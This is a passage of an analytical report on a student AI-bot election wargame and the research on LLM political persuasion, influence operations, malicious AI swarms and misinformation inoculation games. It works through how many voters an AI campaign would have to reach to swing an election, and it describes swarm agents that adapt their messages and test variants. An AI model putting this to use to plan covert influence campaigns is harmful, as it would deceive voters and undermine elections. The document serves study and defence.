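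### BluePrint, a test of what users do next

BluePrint is a dataset for checking whether simulated social media users behave like real ones. It contains 6.8 million actions by 236,331 users of Bluesky, which Legit Social resembles in design. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues collected the data in March 2025 from discussions related to the Canadian federal election. They removed identifying details and grouped users with similar posts so that a model learns to imitate a type of user instead of a particular person.

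In the test, an LLM reads a series of posts and predicts what a user of a certain type would do next, such as reply, like a post or follow its author. People shown a real post and an artificial one picked out the real one only 71.9% of the time when the artificial post came from the best model that had not been trained on the data. When it came from a small model trained on the data, they were right 56.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

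The training barely helped the small model predict actions, raising its score from 0.33 to at most 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated voter can therefore write like a person without behaving like one. Even if students found Kingston's voters convincing to read, that would not show that they behaved like real voters.

BluePrint could help the organisers check whether simulated voters like, repost and reply as often as real users do. It is less useful for checking what they read, because it leaves out posts that people saw and ignored. It also has no record of the users' private opinions or votes, and according to the paper, Bluesky's users probably leaned left.

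### What calibrating Kingston's voters would take

The organisers could begin without recruiting anyone, because both Pohl and colleagues and Chuang and colleagues have released their data. They could give Kingston's simulated voters the same starting opinions as the people in those studies, show them the same comments or discussions, and compare the changes. If 30% of people changed their answer and 60% of simulated voters did, the simulated voters would be too easy to persuade. This first test would not cover posts about Kingston.

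To check whether simulated voters behave like real ones, the organisers would need to show students' posts to real people and show a comparison group something neutral. They would have to tell participants that the election was fictional, which makes the experiment safe but gives people less reason to defend their choice of candidate.

Suppose 800 people start out preferring Castillo. Half read 20 posts for Hawthorne, and 6% of them switch. The other half read 20 neutral posts, and 2% switch. The posts have added about 4 percentage points. In the simplified update rule from earlier, where every post has the same chance p of converting a reader, the organisers would solve

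1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.04

which gives a p of about 0.002, or one conversion for every 490 readings. A voter who read 100 posts would then have an 18% chance of switching. With 400 people in each group, however, the added effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.7 points, which puts the chance after 100 posts between 6% and 29%. The estimate also assumes that the hundredth post is as persuasive as the first. To check that, the organisers would need to vary how many posts people read.

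They would also need realistic starting opinions. LLMs are poor at inventing these, so the organisers could survey people on the issues in the game and copy the spread of their answers, including the extreme ones. As with TeleTwin, setting rates of reading, posting and liking in the code would be safer than requesting them in a prompt. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to opinions, with an explicit updating rule that researchers can set separately for each agent. Kingston's organisers could use such a rule to make committed supporters harder to persuade than undecided voters, by amounts they had measured in people.

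The last step is to test the simulated voters on data not used to fit them. The organisers could calibrate with posts from the first three weeks of the contest, then predict how a new group of people would respond to posts from the fourth. They should bring some participants back every week for a month, because a single session cannot show whether opinions last or whether the simulation drifts. People in a paid study read the posts in front of them, while real voters scroll past most of what they see. The organisers would have to measure separately how often people skip posts, or the calibrated voters would still give the bots too much attention.

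## Comparing the result with evidence from real people and elections

To change a real election, bots have to reach enough voters and change some of their minds. Those changes have to last until voting day and outnumber the ones won by the other side. The Kingston re-run measured the combined effect of these steps as a swing of 1.78 percentage points. Researchers have studied the steps separately among real people. They have found strong evidence that AI text can change minds, but much weaker evidence that covert bots reach many voters or change how they vote.

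### Whether AI text changes minds

Two sets of large experiments on this question appeared in December 2025, one in Nature and one in Science. In the Nature paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had LLMs argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with Americans about the 2024 presidential election. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an LLM. In a Nature commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that participants' support for the candidate the LLM argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

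A two-point move on a scale might not change anyone's vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Harris's share rose by 2.13 percentage points after people talked to the pro-Harris LLM, and Trump's rose by 1.41 points after they talked to the pro-Trump LLM. In a similar experiment around Canada's 2025 election, the gains were 4.99 points for Mark Carney and 7.20 for Pierre Poilievre. When the researchers told the LLM to avoid facts and evidence, Poilievre's gain fell to 2.46 points.

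*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, covered less familiar questions. In the study, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Conversations with the leading LLMs moved people's average agreement with a political statement by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. People probably change their views more on such issues because they have thought about them less than about Trump. Kingston's voters had no long history with their candidates either, because the candidates were invented, so these larger effects may be the fairer comparison.

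The same experiments cast doubt on a tactic some UNSW teams used in the wargame, writing posts for individual voters. Giving an LLM personal information about its listener added only 0.43 points on average, while telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. The methods that made LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, compared LLMs with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. The LLMs were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Their advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers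 held the LLMs to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the effect fell by 4.2 points, and the LLMs did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Posts on Legit Social were short, so the player bots could not have used this advantage within a single post.

Most of the persuasive effect fades over time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of it remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the US election experiment at about a third. In the 2026 study, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The timing of a campaign therefore matters a great deal, and Kingston's contest lasted only four weeks.

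LLMs can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs ask people to sign real petitions with their real names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The LLM versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. For example, the fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

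All of Kingston's simulated voters apparently cast a ballot, so the bots could gain votes only by changing preferences. Where voting is optional, a campaign can also win by getting its own supporters to vote or discouraging the other side's. In the US, Lin and colleagues found that the pro-Harris LLM raised Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.37 points, and the pro-Trump LLM raised Trump supporters' by 2.64. Kingston's re-run could therefore understate the effect real bots might have through turnout, even if its voters were too easy to persuade.

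### From a paid conversation to a post in a feed

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. Conversations in the Science experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and the median conversation in the comparison with debaters lasted 14 minutes. According to Nature Asia, Nature's regional site, participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. People scrolling through a feed haven't agreed to take part in anything, and they usually move on within seconds.

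A feed post also cannot adapt to a reader's objections unless the reader replies, but this may matter less than it seems. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some people read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 points with GPT-4o (a 41% gain) and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5 (52%). The message alone must therefore have moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

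A written message can have much of the effect of a conversation if people read it, but most people barely look at posts in a real feed. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, measured this on Facebook with the racial justice organisation Color of Change. They paid to show its posts to about a million US users, limiting each advertisement to one showing per user. Some users saw a post without comments, and others saw the same post with two comments. Only about 0.25% of the users who saw a post without comments clicked to expand it. Comments raised that share by about 0.05 percentage points.

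People can read the visible part of a post without clicking, so the 0.25% is not a reading rate. But it gives some idea of how much reading a feed differs from having a 14-minute conversation, or from the way a simulated voter processes every post it is shown.

Donati and Song's experiment also supports the UNSW organisers' observation that criticism attracts more engagement than praise. Comments opposing the post raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. But in a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to Color of Change by 7.2%. A student team whose posts attracted hostile replies could likewise have moved up the engagement rankings while losing votes for its candidate. The comments came from real Facebook users, so the experiment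 shows how a few loud people can influence a larger audience, but not whether bots could do it as well.

The effect may be smaller still if readers suspect that a bot is politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they think the LLM is politically biased. Suspecting only that a message came from a bot may matter less, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

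Private conversations could become a more important threat than public posts. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. The December 2025 experiments are a closer guide to these conversations than to the public posts the UNSW students wrote, although a campaign would still need people to answer its first message.

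### How many people real operations reach

Much of what outsiders know about AI-assisted influence operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since then, including some involved in scams and hacking. Its June 2025 report had ten cases, including covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, from February 2026, listed four covert influence operations. In June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI had banned.

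The number of operations reveals little about their audience. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI described one that targeted the company and spread false claims that outsiders had obtained ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI placed it in Category One of the Breakout Scale, the lowest of six levels, because the activity stayed on one platform and did not spread to new audiences. Most of the posts OpenAI identified had little or no visible engagement, and it found no sign that genuine accounts with large followings had repeated the claims.

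An operation on a real platform can buy or fake 39 likes, as one UNSW team did, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that this would get its posts onto a page that everyone sees. The largest difference between Kingston and the documented cases is probably that a real operation has to compete for attention with everything else people could be reading or watching, rather than with other teams' bots.

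In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, OpenAI argues that measuring Chinese influence operations by likes and retweets misses the point. It describes an organised system that combines online manipulation with offline coercion of dissidents at home and critics and officials abroad. One user with links to Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. A campaign that frightens a dissident into silence has succeeded even if nobody else reads it. That is a good reason to take such operations seriously, but it doesn't make them better at winning votes.

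The reports also give an incomplete sample. OpenAI can see what people do with its own models, but not what they do with open models on their own computers. The operations it catches may be clumsier than those it misses, and likes and replies do not count people who read a post without reacting. The evidence therefore shows that using AI does not guarantee an audience, but it does not rule out that some operations have found one.

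### Whether votes changed in 2016 and afterwards

The best-measured case predates modern LLMs. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of 1,496 US Twitter users with records of the posts that appeared in their feeds. This let them compare people's views before the campaign with their later views and votes, and check whether those with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed differently.

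About 32 million Americans had at least one of the campaign's posts in their feeds over eight months, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

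Other political content also greatly outnumbered the Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Russian posts made up just under 3% of the combined total. By comparison, player bots wrote about 60% of all content on Legit Social.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion or voting. They estimated that the posts reduced Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a reduction of 1.15 to an increase of 0.78. Even the largest increase in that range is less than half of Kingston's swing. About 21% of US adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among its users would have amounted to about 0.16 points nationally, if they voted at the same rate as everyone else.

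Eady and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they say they cannot establish cause and effect. They knew which posts were in people's feeds but not which posts people had read. Their estimates also depend heavily on the few users who saw a lot of Russian content. A campaign that reached undecided voters might have had a different effect. The study also does not cover Facebook or Russia's hacking. It is good evidence that this Twitter campaign did not change many votes, but weaker evidence about better-targeted campaigns.

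It would also have mattered in Kingston if only a small share of voters had seen the bots' posts. If the posts had reached only 10% of the electorate, or 400 voters, a net of nearly 18% of them would have had to switch to Hawthorne to produce the same 71-vote swing. If most of the 400 had already supported him, there might not have been enough voters left to convert.

A later assessment covered many elections in less detail. According to Government Technology, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in the UK studied more than 100 national elections held since 2023. They identified AI interference in 19 and found no clear signs that the results differed significantly from what polls had predicted. That would rule out a large effect, but not one of a point or two, because polls are often wrong by more than that. The comparison would also miss any effect on voters before the final polls, because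 the polls would already include it.

### The case against alarm and the warning about swarms

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in July 2025, Simon and Altay argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Their case rests largely on how hard it is to persuade voters. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, they detected no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates.

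Simon and Altay add that party loyalties, social identity and personal circumstances shape how people vote before a campaign begins, and that a new message has to compete with these influences and with many other messages. They also worry that exaggerated fear of AI distracts from more direct threats to elections, such as preventing people from voting or intimidating election officials.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), which Science published in January 2026, makes the opposite case. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Kingston's player bots had some of these features. They coordinated, and some copied whatever was trending, but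 students supervised them closely and they operated on a single platform.

Schroeder and colleagues worry more about false consensus than about any single message. People often judge what is normal or true by what others seem to think. A swarm could spread the same idea through many separate communities, adapting the language to each, until the idea appeared to have wide and independent support. A message that is unpersuasive on its own might still influence people if many others seemed to agree with it. The chatbot experiments do not test this effect, because their participants talked to one partner at a time.

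Each paper addresses the other's strongest evidence. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the 2016 Russian Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human work, which AI could overcome, and note that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust. Simon and Altay argue that producing material was never the main obstacle, because cheaper posts don't give people more time to read and more content makes each item harder to notice.

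Schroeder and colleagues also respond to that problem by suggesting that agents could map social networks, join communities where people are likely to listen, and test many versions of a message to see which ones spread. If this worked, it would improve targeting as well as output. They present it as a projection that depends on how platforms choose and moderate content, and they acknowledge that people may move to smaller groups or trusted news outlets. In October 2026, Schroeder and a different group of researchers applied the concern to Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*.

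The December 2025 experiments, published after *Don't Panic (Yet)*, weaken Simon and Altay's argument about persuasion by showing that a short conversation with an LLM can move voters more than an advertisement usually does. Their argument about reach has held up better, and some of the experimenters agree with it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to AI-driven political action may be getting people to engage at all. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness.

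The Kingston results support the warning about swarms only for platforms that reward coordinated activity and do little to detect it. On such a platform, a few dozen small teams can take over much of what people see. The results don't show whether operators could do this on a platform that tries to stop them. The wargame also provides little evidence about the other harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, such as mass harassment of journalists or flooding the web with material that future LLMs will learn from. Those harms could be serious even if no votes changed.

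### What a 1.78-point swing would take

For two campaigns, A and B, a simple formula brings together reach, persuasion and opposition:

swing to A = (rₐ × mₐ) − (r_b × m_b)

Here r is the share of voters that a campaign reaches, and m is the share of those voters it moves to its candidate. If campaign A reaches 50% of voters and moves 6% of them, it gains 3 points. If campaign B reaches 40% and moves 3%, it takes back 1.2 points. The swing to A is 1.8 points, about the same as in Kingston.

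In Kingston, both values of r were probably close to 100%, because bots wrote most of the content and every voter saw the same homepage. If so, the two campaigns' values of m differed by only 1.78 percentage points. That is less than the effect of a single conversation with the pro-Harris LLM in the US experiment, so by this measure the persuasion in Kingston was not unusually large. Each campaign could still have moved far more voters than the net figure shows. Reaching nearly every voter would be much harder in a real country.

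The next table shows how much of an electorate a campaign would have to reach to produce the same swing without any opposition. The values of m for conversations come from Lin and colleagues. The value for advertising is the 0.7 points that Eady and colleagues cite from earlier research. The last column assumes that a third of the effect lasts until voting day, roughly the share that remained after a month in the US experiment.

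| Type of persuasion | Share moved (m) | Reach needed if people vote at once | Reach needed if a third of the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation for Poilievre, Canada | 7.20% | 25% | 74% |
| Conversation for Carney, Canada | 4.99% | 36% | Over 100% |
| Conversation for Harris, US | 2.13% | 84% | Over 100% |
| Conversation for Trump, US | 1.41% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Advertising | 0.7% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

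Where the table shows more than 100%, the campaign would fall short even if it reached every voter once. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave that for future research. The table also slightly overstates what the campaign could achieve, because it counts everyone who moves as having switched from the other candidate. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home adds a vote to one side without taking one from the other, which in a close race changes the vote share by only about half as much.

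In an electorate of 10 million, 1.78% is 178,000 votes. At the pro-Harris rate, winning them would take about 8.4 million conversations. If each lasted nine minutes, as in the Science experiments, voters would spend about 1.25 million hours on them. An LLM could easily hold that many conversations, but the campaign would have trouble finding 8.4 million people willing to take part.

Posts need less effort from readers than conversations do, but a campaign would need a great many of them. Suppose a voter has a 0.25% chance of opening any given post, as on Facebook, and opening one has as much effect as a conversation with the pro-Harris LLM. The chance of opening at least one of n posts is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)ⁿ, which reaches 84% when n is about 720. Over a four-week campaign, that is 26 posts a day in every voter's feed, compared with an average of four a day from the Russian accounts in 2016.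 The true number could be lower, because people absorb some posts without opening them. It could also be much higher, because a glance at a post is unlikely to have as much effect as a conversation, and the same few enthusiasts may open most of the posts.

A campaign sometimes needs less than 1.78 points. Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by 0.77 points. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a switch by 0.39% of voters would have reversed that result. At the pro-Harris rate, a campaign could have achieved this by talking to 18% of the state's voters immediately before they voted. That would still be a very large operation, but a more plausible one.

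The calculation changes again if both sides use LLMs. At the rates in the US experiment, an LLM campaign for Harris and one for Trump that each reached 18% of voters would have produced a net swing of 0.13 points, too little to change the winner in Wisconsin. Both would have had to reach about 53% of voters for the net swing to be large enough. If both had reached every voter, the net swing would have been 0.72 points, but the two measured effects are close enough that the true difference could be zero.

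## Measuring what the players learned

Capture the Narrative could teach students well even if it was a poor guide to real elections. Its organisers hoped that making fake content would help students recognise it. They surveyed the players before and after the contest and found no increase in students' confidence that they could spot bots. To the organisers' surprise, students also felt far less guilt about spreading misinformation afterwards.

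### What an inoculation game does

Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s, takes its name from vaccination. An inoculation warns people that someone will try to mislead them, then shows them a weak example of the manipulation and explains what is wrong with it. The warning should motivate them to resist, and the example should give them practice.

In Bad News, the best-known game based on the theory, players spread misinformation on a simulated social network and try to gain followers and credibility. They learn six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The examples are humorous, which makes their flaws easy to see. In Cranky Uncle, players instead take quizzes about misleading arguments, such as the use of fake experts, and a cartoon uncle gets angrier as they learn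 to recognise his tricks.

The UNSW contest gave students the same role that Bad News gives its players but left out much of the treatment. Students made their posts as effective as they could rather than deliberately weak, and the leaderboard rewarded them when those posts spread. The published accounts don't mention anyone explaining to students how a reader could have seen through a successful post.

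### How well the games work

Bad News has a large effect that fades quickly. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 674 people. Immediately after playing, players rated misleading posts as less reliable than a control group did. The effect size (d), which is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, was 0.78, meaning the average player was more sceptical than about 78% of the control group. Nine days later the effect was 0.24, small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.061), and after 29 days there was no significant effect.

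The effect of a written message about climate science lasted longer, measuring 0.28 after 29 days. Across the study's experiments, how much people remembered was the best predictor of how long the protection lasted. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence suggesting that Bad News could work for up to three months.

Doubting false posts is useful only if people don't also start doubting true ones. For example, a player might reject 10 of 20 false headlines and 4 of 20 true ones before a game, then 14 false and 8 true ones afterwards. A test with only false headlines would show a clear improvement, but the player has mostly become more suspicious of all headlines.

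Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists over a dozen earlier experiments, most of which found that players became more suspicious of all news but little or no better at telling true from false. One study of 1,002 people in India had found a clear improvement, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the test to 150 Indian participants, swapped the sets for half of them, and found no improvement (p = 0.63).

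*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that games and videos helped people tell true news from false without making them more suspicious overall. Pooled data can reveal a small benefit that a study of 150 people would miss, especially one with only two true headlines in each test. The two papers' findings on general suspicion are harder to reconcile. Overall, the evidence supports a small average improvement in telling true from false, much smaller than the 0.78 effect on doubting false posts.

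Control groups also matter because people can do better on a second test when they have seen the questions before. In *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians*, Vasiliadis, Cook and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 198 people to play a version of Cranky Uncle or watch a video about climate change. They found no significant difference between the groups in vaccine attitudes, recognition of misinformation or trust in institutions, either immediately or three weeks later. Studies in Uganda, Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda had found improvements by comparing players' answers before and after the game. The Australian trial doesn't prove those studies wrong, because it was too small to detect a modest effect and the populations differed.

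Weak evaluation is common in this field. Of the 54 games that Abed and colleagues reviewed, only 17 had a published study that measured learning quantitatively. They also cite an earlier review of 15 studies. Only eight of those studies had a formal control group, and the median playing time was 15 minutes.

### The UNSW survey

The UNSW survey had no control group. Vassar and colleagues surveyed 256 students before the contest and 83 after, and compared the before and after answers of students who completed both surveys. Most questions used a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

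The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on how much each student's answer changed. Suppose five students' answers change by +1, +2, −1, +3 and +2. The test ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and gives ties the average rank. The changes of one point get rank 1.5, the changes of two points get 3.5, and the change of three points gets 5. The ranks of the increases add up to 13.5, and the single decrease has rank 1.5. If the contest had no effect, the two totals should be similar. In this example, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 19% of the time (p = 0.19), so five students are too few to show an effect.

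| What students rated | Median before | Median after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots' influence on public opinion | 1 | 1 | Above 0.09 |
| Concern about bots | 2 | 2 | Above 0.09 |
| How common bot content is | 2 | 2 | Above 0.09 |
| Confidence in spotting bots | 3 | 3 | Above 0.09 |
| Willingness to create various kinds of content | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | Above 0.05 |
| Guilt, regret, shame, anxiety and wish to correct misinformation | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 | Below 0.00002 |

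The contest had little room to raise awareness, as the first row shows, because at least half the students already strongly agreed that bots influence public opinion. That might be expected of people who had signed up for a contest about bots. Median confidence had room to rise from 3, the neutral answer, but did not.

The survey could still have missed a small gain in confidence. Even with 83 matched pairs, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.3 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials of Bad Vaxx, a game about vaccine misinformation. In the largest trial, the game raised players' confidence in judging misinformation by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The UNSW result therefore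 makes a large gain unlikely, but not a gain of the size Bad Vaxx produced.

Vassar and colleagues suggest that four weeks may have been too short to change attitudes. That seems unlikely, since other games have produced measurable effects in under half an hour. The lack of explanations of how each trick works is a more likely cause.

### Confidence, skill and the 59% figure

The organisers did not test whether students could spot bots, and students' confidence does not show whether they could. Someone who has just built a convincing bot may reasonably feel less sure of recognising one. A finalist quoted by Open Forum said, "It's really difficult to distinguish between genuine and manufactured posts," and may have learned something important without becoming more confident. Vassar and colleagues conclude that the contest did not deliver the "bot-detection inoculation" they had hoped for,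 but their survey shows only that students did not report feeling better at detection.

Vassar and colleagues also misstate one of their own results. In their discussion, they write that 59% of respondents could not tell the organisers' simulated voters from rival teams' bots. According to their results section, 40% of the 69 students who answered believed they could tell the two apart, 32% were neutral and 27% (about 19 people) reported difficulty. The 59% combines the last two groups, so it wrongly counts neutral students as unable to tell the difference.

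Even that figure doesn't measure the ability to tell bots from humans, since both kinds of account were AI. Mackey-Laws's article lists among the contest's lessons that bots are becoming indistinguishable from humans, but the organisers have published no test of this. They could have tested it with the account that each team operated by hand, if the students wrote those posts themselves.

### The call for digital literacy

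After the contest, the organisers wrote in a January 2026 article that Australians urgently needed more digital literacy to recognise fake content. Masood told Mackey-Laws, "Awareness is the most powerful tool we have right now." The headline of Mackey-Laws's article described the contest as training students to "detect – and defeat" AI misinformation.

The survey does not support that headline. The players spent up to four weeks surrounded by AI-made propaganda but reported no significant change in awareness or confidence. Most already believed that bots were common and influential, so if awareness were enough, they should have been well protected before they started. The contest may show why people need to recognise fake content, but it provides no evidence that this kind of teaching helps them do it.

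The pooled evidence for inoculation games is a better argument for digital literacy. It supports teaching people to recognise specific techniques and testing whether they can, which is more demanding than raising awareness.

### Why students felt less guilty

Before the contest, students expressed strong guilt about deliberately spreading misinformation (average answer 1.72), regret (1.73) and a wish to correct false content (1.71). Afterwards, the median answers to the questions about emotions ranged from neutral to mild disagreement. Chance does not plausibly explain this very large change.

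Vassar and colleagues suggest that a competitive setting with few consequences can reduce people's discomfort. This would be a form of habituation, in which repeating an act weakens the emotional response to it. If they are right, students on the teams that posted most should have changed most. The organisers could check this by comparing the survey answers with each team's post count.

Students may instead have understood the questions differently the second time. Before the contest, "spreading misinformation" probably made them think of deceiving real people, but four weeks later it may have made them think of bots arguing about an invented election. Feeling no guilt about that is reasonable. The paper lists the topics of these questions but not their full wording, so readers can't judge how easily students could have read them this way.

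Dropouts complicate the result but cannot fully explain it. The test compared each student's two answers, so the average could not shift simply because guiltier students had left. But students who became uncomfortable may have been more likely to quit or ignore the second survey, which would leave those whose guilt had faded. Vassar and colleagues found no significant difference in technical skills between students who stayed and those who left (p = 0.407). They could make the same comparison using the guilt answers from the first survey.

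Without a control group, the organisers also can't rule out that answers would have changed anyway. Extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people repeat a survey. But students' answers about the influence of bots also began at the extreme end of the scale, and their median did not move. There is also no obvious outside event that would have reduced guilt this much in four weeks.

The most likely main explanation is that students were thinking of the game. Their stated willingness to create misinformation did not change significantly, even when the question involved an employer telling them to do it. If the contest had made them comfortable with deceiving real people, those answers should probably have changed too. But what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do, so the organisers should not dismiss habituation.

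### The ethics of playing the villain

The survey provides better evidence that the contest taught students to build bots for manipulation than that it taught them to defend against such bots. Before the contest, 75% had never used a social media platform's official API. Afterwards, half agreed that building a bot for Legit Social was easy, although students without Python experience found it harder. Pearce told Mackey-Laws that "we're not teaching people to build bots to manipulate others," which describes the organisers' intention, but students did learn to build them.

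Security courses have long accepted this trade-off because students who learn to break into a server usually also learn what to repair. Learning to spread propaganda teaches less about defending against it. A student who can run 40 accounts knows that coordinated likes are possible, but an ordinary reader often can't see the coordination. The case for teaching the attack depends on also teaching students to recognise it, or on the planned blue-team phase.

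A reasonable argument for having players act as the villain is that they may feel uncomfortable with what they are doing, which may motivate them to resist manipulation later. Appel and colleagues tested this in three randomised trials with 2,326 people, using two versions of the game Bad Vaxx. Players helped four characters spread vaccine misinformation in one version and fought those characters in the other.

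Both versions helped players tell manipulative posts from others, with an effect of 0.31 for players who fought misinformation and 0.16 for those who spread it. The difference between the versions was not significant in any single trial, so fighting misinformation may not be better for learning detection. But players who fought it made significantly better decisions about what to share in two of the three trials. Organisers therefore can't justify the villain's role by assuming that it teaches more. That role may still attract more players or give them a better understanding of how a campaign works, and those are legitimate reasons to use it with adult volunteers.

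Vassar and colleagues recommend structured weekly debriefs for future contests but don't say what these should cover. A useful session could take one successful post, name the technique, and ask students what a reader could have checked and whom the post would have harmed on a real network. This would add the explanation that an inoculation needs, and weekly repetition should help students remember it. Students could also say whether their role had begun to trouble them or had stopped troubling them.

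### Win the Farm

The ethical questions are more pressing when the players are children. Win the Farm, the school version, is set on George Orwell's Animal Farm just after the pig Snowball is exiled. Students choose their bot's personality, topics and main tactics, according to UNSW's October 2025 announcement. Kids News' *Kids coming of age alongside AI is what Media Literacy Week’s about* reports that students in Years 7 and 8 at Ballina Coast High School in New South Wales are among the first to play.

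The game does not require students to lie. *George Orwell's Animal Farm Gets AI Makeover* (Ross, 2025) reports that they can tell a bot to be funny or to speak only the truth, and that the aim is to test how such settings affect its influence. That is a better task for a 13-year-old than winning by any means. It also resembles an experiment, although students would need to change one setting at a time to learn much from it.

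Jake Renzella of UNSW said the game would help young Australians protect themselves. Neither UNSW nor Day of AI Australia appears to have published evidence that it does. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Day of AI Australia's workshops, not the game, using surveys of 205 students beforehand and 163 afterwards. A Year 8 student told Ross that he was fairly confident he could recognise AI-generated material. A teacher could test whether he can in ten minutes by showing him 20 examples, half of them made by people.

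### A better evaluation

To find out whether the contest works, the organisers could randomly assign registered teams to play now or in a later round. The waiting teams would be the control group and take the same tests at the same times. The organisers should assign whole teams, because teammates learn from one another.

The main test should ask students to rate how likely unfamiliar social media accounts are to be bots, when half are bots and half are run by people. The organisers could calculate how often a student gave a randomly chosen bot a higher rating than a randomly chosen person. Guessing would produce 50%, and a perfect judge would score 100%. Unlike a count of bots caught, this score does not improve when a student becomes more suspicious of everyone. The test should use two sets of accounts, with half the students seeing each set first.

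The accounts should come with posting times and lists of who liked each post. People in the BluePrint tests could barely tell a trained model's posts from real ones, so text alone may offer too few clues for any training to help. Students who have run dozens of coordinated bots might be better at recognising patterns across accounts, and a test based on single posts would not measure that skill.

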